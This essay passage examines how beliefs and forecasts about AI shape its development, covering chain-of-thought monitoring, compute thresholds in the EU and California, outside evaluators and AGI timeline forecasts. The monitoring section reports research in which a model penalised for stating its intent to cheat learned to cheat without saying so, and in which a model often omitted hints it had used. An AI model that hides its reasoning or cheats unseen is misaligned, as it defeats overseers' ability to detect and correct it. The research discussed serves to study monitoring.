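Moonshot released the model anyway. It argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been available for at least three months, so its release would not extend what the best AI could do. This argument assumes that a model's danger depends on how its capabilities compare with those of the best existing models. But the owner of a closed model can block a user or withdraw the model, whereas nobody can recall downloaded weights.

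### Reading a model's reasoning

Some safety plans rely on a theory of how models think. One such plan is to have a person or another program read a reasoning model's chain of thought for signs of trouble. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several leading labs, universities and institutes made the case for this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, arguing that a model needs its chain of thought as working memory on hard tasks. A complicated harmful plan would therefore probably leave traces in the text, while a simple one might not.

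Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to monitor models' chains of thought fragile, because training could destroy it. OpenAI researchers had reported in March 2025 that a model penalised for writing about its intention to cheat learned to cheat without mentioning it. Korbak and colleagues therefore advised developers to be careful about any training that rewards chains of thought for looking good, to measure how informative the chains remain, and to publish the results.

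Few beliefs about AI are made more or less true as directly by developers' actions as the belief that chains of thought are informative. If labs leave the chains alone because they believe this, the chains are more likely to stay informative, which is Barnesian performativity. If labs trust the chains so much that they train models to produce reassuring ones, the belief becomes less true, which is counterperformativity. Labs can measure both effects because they occur through training.

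Measurements of how well a model's chain of thought reveals its reasoning are mixed so far. Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint planted in a question, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. But those questions were often simple enough to answer without much reasoning. In December 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and that the amounts of reinforcement learning they studied had not noticeably made them less informative. Outside evaluators still wanted to see models' reasoning in 2026. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 with its reasoning visible for its September assessment.

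A model's chain of thought can become less useful even if its developer wants to preserve its value. The developer might train models to reason more briefly to save money, or adopt a design that does more of its reasoning in numbers than in words. A lab that had stopped checking whether the chain of thought was still useful would then be relying on an outdated belief.

### Computation as a legal threshold

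AI laws rely on the scaling hypothesis more directly than any lab's framework does. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. Both compute thresholds are based on the assumptions that more computation makes a model more capable and that greater capability makes it more dangerous.

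A developer who followed the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter would reach the European threshold with about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens, and California's with about 910 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. Training GPT-3 took about a thirtieth of the compute set as the European threshold.

A fixed threshold becomes less accurate as methods improve. If California counted operations the way Anthropic's chief architect does, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below the state's threshold, even though they are far more capable than any model that existed when legislators set it.

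Distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher", weakens the link further. Suppose the teacher has a trillion parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Generating a trillion tokens with it takes about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, and training a student with 70 billion parameters on that text takes another 4 × 10²³. The European rules count the operations used to generate training text as well as those used in training, but the student's total is only about a quarter of the threshold. The student would not match its teacher at everything, but it could learn much of what the text covers.

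Both thresholds exclude the computation a finished model uses when people run it. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains in mathematics, programming and science from letting models use more computation on intermediate steps before they answer. A company can let a finished model reason for a hundred times as long without adding to its training total. Reinforcement learning before release does count, so the laws cover only part of the shift to reasoning models.

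Caputo similarly warned in 2025 that laws built around pretraining would fit poorly if labs moved to other methods. He thought pretraining might be reaching a limit. That limit did not prove permanent, but his point about the law still holds because it depends only on labs having other ways to improve a model.

If regulators set a size threshold, developers could also keep their models just below it, which would weaken the link between size and danger. There is no clear evidence that any leading lab has done this. Developers already have a strong commercial reason to prefer smaller models.

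In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter. A developer can estimate the computation before training begins, when there is no model to test yet, and outsiders can check the figure. They agree that computation is an imperfect measure of risk and shouldn't decide by itself which precautions apply. European law makes some allowance for this. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk.

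### Acting before the evidence arrives

All of these policies rest on a theory that nobody has fully tested. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", because rules made too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had not shown that the danger was real, but such an attack could be so harmful that waiting for proof would have been a poor choice.

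If safeguards prevent an attack, the record looks the same as it would if the danger had never existed. Similarly, when a hospital arranges extra care for a patient likely to be readmitted and the patient stays well, it can't tell whether the care helped or the prediction was wrong. Precaution justifies acting on an uncertain belief, but it also makes it more important to test that belief separately.

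Outside evaluators can help if they start from different assumptions. METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It objected that the report relied on a small staff survey, and thought the argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research at an earlier stage of automation. By August Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated research. METR may have influenced the change, but the order of events doesn't establish that. METR's later finding of a doubling is also more credible because, as Mowshowitz notes, its team had not expected substantial acceleration.

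Evaluators' independence has limits, however. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. Another review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though the company made no redactions. Evaluators who work from a lab's own measurements can dispute the lab's interpretation much more easily than they can notice what the lab never measured.

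Another remedy is for a lab to publish, before training a model, which abilities it will test, what score would trigger a precaution and what result would show that its theory was wrong. Anthropic's expectation of faster research would be much easier to judge if the company had named a pace and a date, even in a sealed document that an evaluator could open later.

Advance commitments constrain a lab less if the lab can rewrite them. Anthropic put three new versions of its policy into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Critics such as METR want labs to correct bad thresholds, so revision isn't a fault in itself. A lab could make such changes easier to trust by reporting for a year what the old and new versions would each have required.

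## Forecasts that influence what they forecast

Labs and outside forecasters publish dates by which they expect particular advances. If investors, researchers or governments act on one of these forecasts, they may bring the advance forward or delay it.

### How a forecast can change progress

Forecasts affect AI progress most directly through investment. A forecast that AI will soon do most office work makes a data centre look like a good investment, and more data centres let labs train better models. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, puts the industry's capital spending for 2026 at about $600 billion. He calculates that the data centres would have to bring in about that much revenue every year to give investors a good return. They were earning far less than that in July, so much of the spending rested on expectations. But he also thinks Anthropic was charging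 more than twice what it cost to answer a prompt, so customers were already paying for some of the expansion, regardless of forecasts.

Forecasts can also affect hiring. People who believe them may be drawn to the labs, and a lab that believes them may decide it needs fewer people. The Information reports that human internships at OpenAI were likely to be scarce, and that Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. But Brown was judging a model that OpenAI had already announced, so this is an effect of the model more than of any forecast.

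Forecasts can also influence AI development through rivalry between governments. A government that expects a rival to have much stronger AI soon has a reason to hurry, and when it does, the rival has the same reason. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the large AI companies, argues that talk of imminent AGI has led US administrations of both parties to push American firms ahead. It thinks warnings about human extinction have much the same effect, because they make AI look too powerful to leave to China.

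A forecast can become a research target too. According to Wiblin, labs work harder on coding than on any other skill, partly because they want AI to automate their own research. They would have good reasons to focus on coding anyway, since software can check code automatically and programmers are expensive.

A forecast can also become less accurate because it prompts precautions. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). If companies slowed down because they expected dangerous advances, those advances would come later than predicted. The forecast would then look wrong because people had believed it, an effect called counterperformativity.

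When a lab restricts work on a model as a precaution, the resulting delay might be smaller than intended. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company restricted work on its Astra model in August because of early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the reinforcement learning work the paper analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent the following week, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2 percent, making up for about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that the total dropped by only about 2 percent, so the restrictions mainly shifted training to other models rather than reducing it.

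### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company wanted an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In the post, reproduced in timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), he called these internal goals and said "we may totally fail". In a question session he called them "plausible", according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). The Information described Pachocki's statement of the same dates as a "very specific prediction".

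If a date is a prediction, missing it means that the forecaster misjudged what would happen, but if it is a plan, the company may only have done too little. One way to tell which it is would be to see whether the company responds to slow progress by moving the date or by moving people and computers to the project. Altman said the goals were the "core thrust of our research program", so OpenAI would presumably have moved people and computers. The dates were mainly a plan, though choosing them required predicting that the plan could work.

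MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* presented OpenAI's goals for automating AI research to readers outside the company, together with its plan for $1.4 trillion of computing infrastructure. The goal of building an automated researcher that runs on hundreds of thousands of chips helps justify buying them.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, "according to our measurements", it had reached the first goal. OpenAI defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention. This fits the word "intern", since human interns need help too. But OpenAI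 set the goal, defined it and measured the result, so the exact timing is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

OpenAI's deadline probably had little effect on whether such a system appeared. Anthropic was also automating its research, and METR found that the company's progress had sped up considerably by October 2026. OpenAI would almost certainly have built research agents without announcing a deadline, if only to keep up. The deadline may have affected how much computing power the agents got and what OpenAI chose to call them. The 2028 goal would be a better test if OpenAI published a definition of an "automated AI researcher" now and let outsiders judge whether its system qualified.

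### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and work on their own for days or weeks. Anthropic included this prediction in its recommendations for the government's AI plan, so it was using a forecast to influence policy.

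In autumn 2025, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put Anthropic's prediction in a form people could check. Redwood interpreted powerful AI as AI that could almost completely automate AI research, most remote scientific research, and the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. It would count the prediction as clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. Anthropic hadn't given a probability, so Redwood assumed about 50 percent. Redwood's own estimate was 6 percent.

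Redwood Research also worked backwards from March 2027 to find out what should happen on the way if Anthropic was right.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Tasks AI usually completes at the lab |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | one day of an engineer's work |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | two weeks |
| September 2026 | about 5 times | many months |

By December 2026, AI would have to automate research engineering more or less completely.

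The results so far are mixed. If Cotra's estimate and the polls of Anthropic's staff are roughly right, the speed-up has already exceeded fivefold, though both are loose and measure slightly different things. The length of tasks agents can handle looks well behind schedule, at least at OpenAI, where agents often needed help with a day's work. OpenAI also said in September that people still set its research priorities and judged which results to pursue. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code by September 2025, but Anthropic put the figure for its own code at 80 percent in mid-2026, according to Wiblin.

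The main argument for the 6 percent estimate also looks weak now. Extending METR's trend, Redwood Research expected AI to reach a time horizon of about 16 hours by the end of 2026, but METR's estimate had already reached 14.5 hours in February. Anthropic's prediction will probably fail if it means full automation by early 2027, but progress has been closer to its schedule than Redwood Research expected. Missing by a few months wouldn't make the forecast foolish, since events given a 50 percent chance should fail to happen half the time.

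### "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027"

Two documents by former OpenAI researchers and their collaborators brought forecasts of short AI timelines to a much wider audience. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. He then started an investment fund with the same name, so he clearly acted on his own forecast and had a financial interest in other people believing it. This doesn't show that the essay changed what any lab built.

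*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. During 2027, OpenBrain's systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything. The story has two endings, one in which the company races a Chinese rival and one in which it slows down.

The AI 2027 team said its scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation". In a footnote quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, an exchange on the forum LessWrong, the team wrote that people sometimes present a recommendation as a prediction to make it come true, but that it was not doing this and "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". These statements are about the team's motives, but a forecast can still have an effect its writers don't want, just as a warning about a bank can start a run on it.

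Millions of people read the scenario, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and the American vice president, JD Vance, said in an interview that he had read it. Asked whether the government could pause AI development if AI was getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. The critic SE Gyges takes this as a sign that readers learned to fear China instead of unsafe AI. Another participant replied that American policymakers had seen China as a rival for more than a decade, and that it was encouraging that Vance hadn't dismissed a pause. Finding out whether the scenario changed Vance's mind would require knowing what he thought before he read it.

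Kokotajlo and colleagues have revised their estimates several times. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been the most likely year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. (The most likely year can come before the median if the remaining probability is spread over many later years.) In 2026 they judged that events were moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. They had expected China to merge its leading AI projects by mid-2026, which it apparently hadn't done. They had also underestimated revenue, giving the scenario's leading company annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

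The same team's next work, *AI 2040: Plan A*, openly recommends a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China, in which companies would be open about nearly everything except the models' parameters (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Superintelligence arrives in 2040 in this plan, but that date depends on governments adopting the plan, so it is not a revised forecast.

### Deep hype

Sociologists who study new technologies see such forecasts as a way to gather resources. Nobody can calculate the return on a technology that doesn't exist yet, so investors, researchers and officials rely partly on stories about the future. A shared story lets them coordinate, and their money and work may help make it come true. The economic sociologist Jens Beckert calls these stories "fictional expectations", though he does not mean that they are false.

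*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that AGI is an extreme case of hype. In deep hype, the promise is that civilisation will be transformed at some vague time, so almost nothing that happens now can refute it, whereas ordinary hype fades when something promised soon doesn't arrive. Because AGI has no agreed definition, companies can also change what they promise after a disappointment, which the developer of a specific drug can't easily do.

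This describes the loosest claims about AGI well, but the forecasts above less well. OpenAI named two specific months, and Redwood Research gave Anthropic's prediction a deadline. The *AI 2027* team published figures that people have since checked.

Promises and money aren't enough to make a forecast come true, either. The AI Now Institute cites the Strategic Computing Initiative, a 1980s programme on which the American government spent $1 billion. It had the same support that AGI has now, including military hopes and fear of a foreign rival (then Japan), but it failed to meet its goals.

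The larger difficulty is that most of the recent forecasts were too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. The table includes some of his own predictions and those of superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
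| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Year in which AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | 2026 |

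Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When a leader predicted an advance in six months, six to 18 months was a better estimate.

These results refute the idea that talk of rapid progress was mostly empty. They are less of a problem for a careful version of the sociological argument, which says that expectations attract resources whether or not they are accurate. The company leaders, whose statements the sociologists study, did overpromise a little. Todd's questions also cover only 18 months and mostly concern tests, mathematics and revenue. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on jobs and economic growth by now.

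### Right, influential or both

Forecasts that turn out too low could even be a sign of influence. If optimistic forecasts bring in money that speeds up progress, a forecaster who ignores that effect will forecast too low. But Todd gives more ordinary reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous months would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old and new trends. He also misjudged how scores grow. A rise from 2 to 4 percent is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10 percent is to 20, not 12.

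The most successful forecast about AI in mathematics probably came true without influencing the outcome. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the recent breakthroughs, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt no longer ran a lab, labs already had good reasons to train models on mathematics, and his prediction could hardly have affected whether a proof was correct.

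OpenAI's intern is more likely an example of both. The company was right that the necessary abilities were within reach, and its plan directed work towards them. The same is probably true of the industry's forecasts about its own growth. Without them, investors might have spent much less on data centres, and models would have improved more slowly. But customers chose to pay for the results, and Wiblin points out that it is hard to persuade people to spend tens of billions of dollars on something they find useless.

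### Making forecasts easier to judge

One remedy is to state what a forecast assumes about investment and policy. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25 percent chance that governments will impose a long pause. The forecaster puts the chance of an automated researcher by March 2028 at 20 percent if they do and 60 percent if spending continues, which makes the overall forecast 50 percent. If governments impose the pause and the automated researcher doesn't arrive, readers can judge the forecaster by the 20 percent rather than the overall 50 percent. The *AI 2027* team now does something similar by forecasting what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible.

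Conditional forecasts don't show what causes what. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains the problem with an election. A forecaster might correctly predict a weak economy if the Democrats win, because a weak economy would help them win. In the same way, heavy investment could predict rapid progress because investors had already seen signs of it. Adding more conditions helps, and AI forecasters can handle many more than people can. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, but the condition that matters may not be among the ten.

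Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with the AI industry.

A forecaster can also seal a prediction until its date has passed. A sealed forecast can't influence anyone who hasn't seen it, so its success is better evidence that the forecaster understood what was happening. The forecaster has to register every prediction in advance, or they could reveal only the successful ones. However, a lab that seals a forecast about its own models can still act on it, and sealing a warning keeps it from the people who need it. As a compromise, a panel could forecast many similar questions and publish a random half of its forecasts. If the published ones came true more often, publication had probably influenced events. The effect would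 have to be large to show up, since most forecasts have few readers and there aren't many similar questions about AI.

When an influential forecast is already public, companies and governments could record whether they used it in a decision and what they would have done without it. Such a record would have helped with interpreting Vance's interview. But people often cite a forecast to justify something they had already decided, so the record is convincing only if they wrote down their plans before reading the forecast.

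Relying on forecasters with no financial interest in AI can make forecasts less accurate. In Todd's results, superforecasters had less reason to exaggerate than company leaders but made larger errors. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and that AI solved one in September. The AI forecasters made this mistake even though the best of them usually come from specialised start-ups rather than the large labs. Company leaders probably did better because they could see unreleased models, so independent forecasters would need similar access to match their accuracy.
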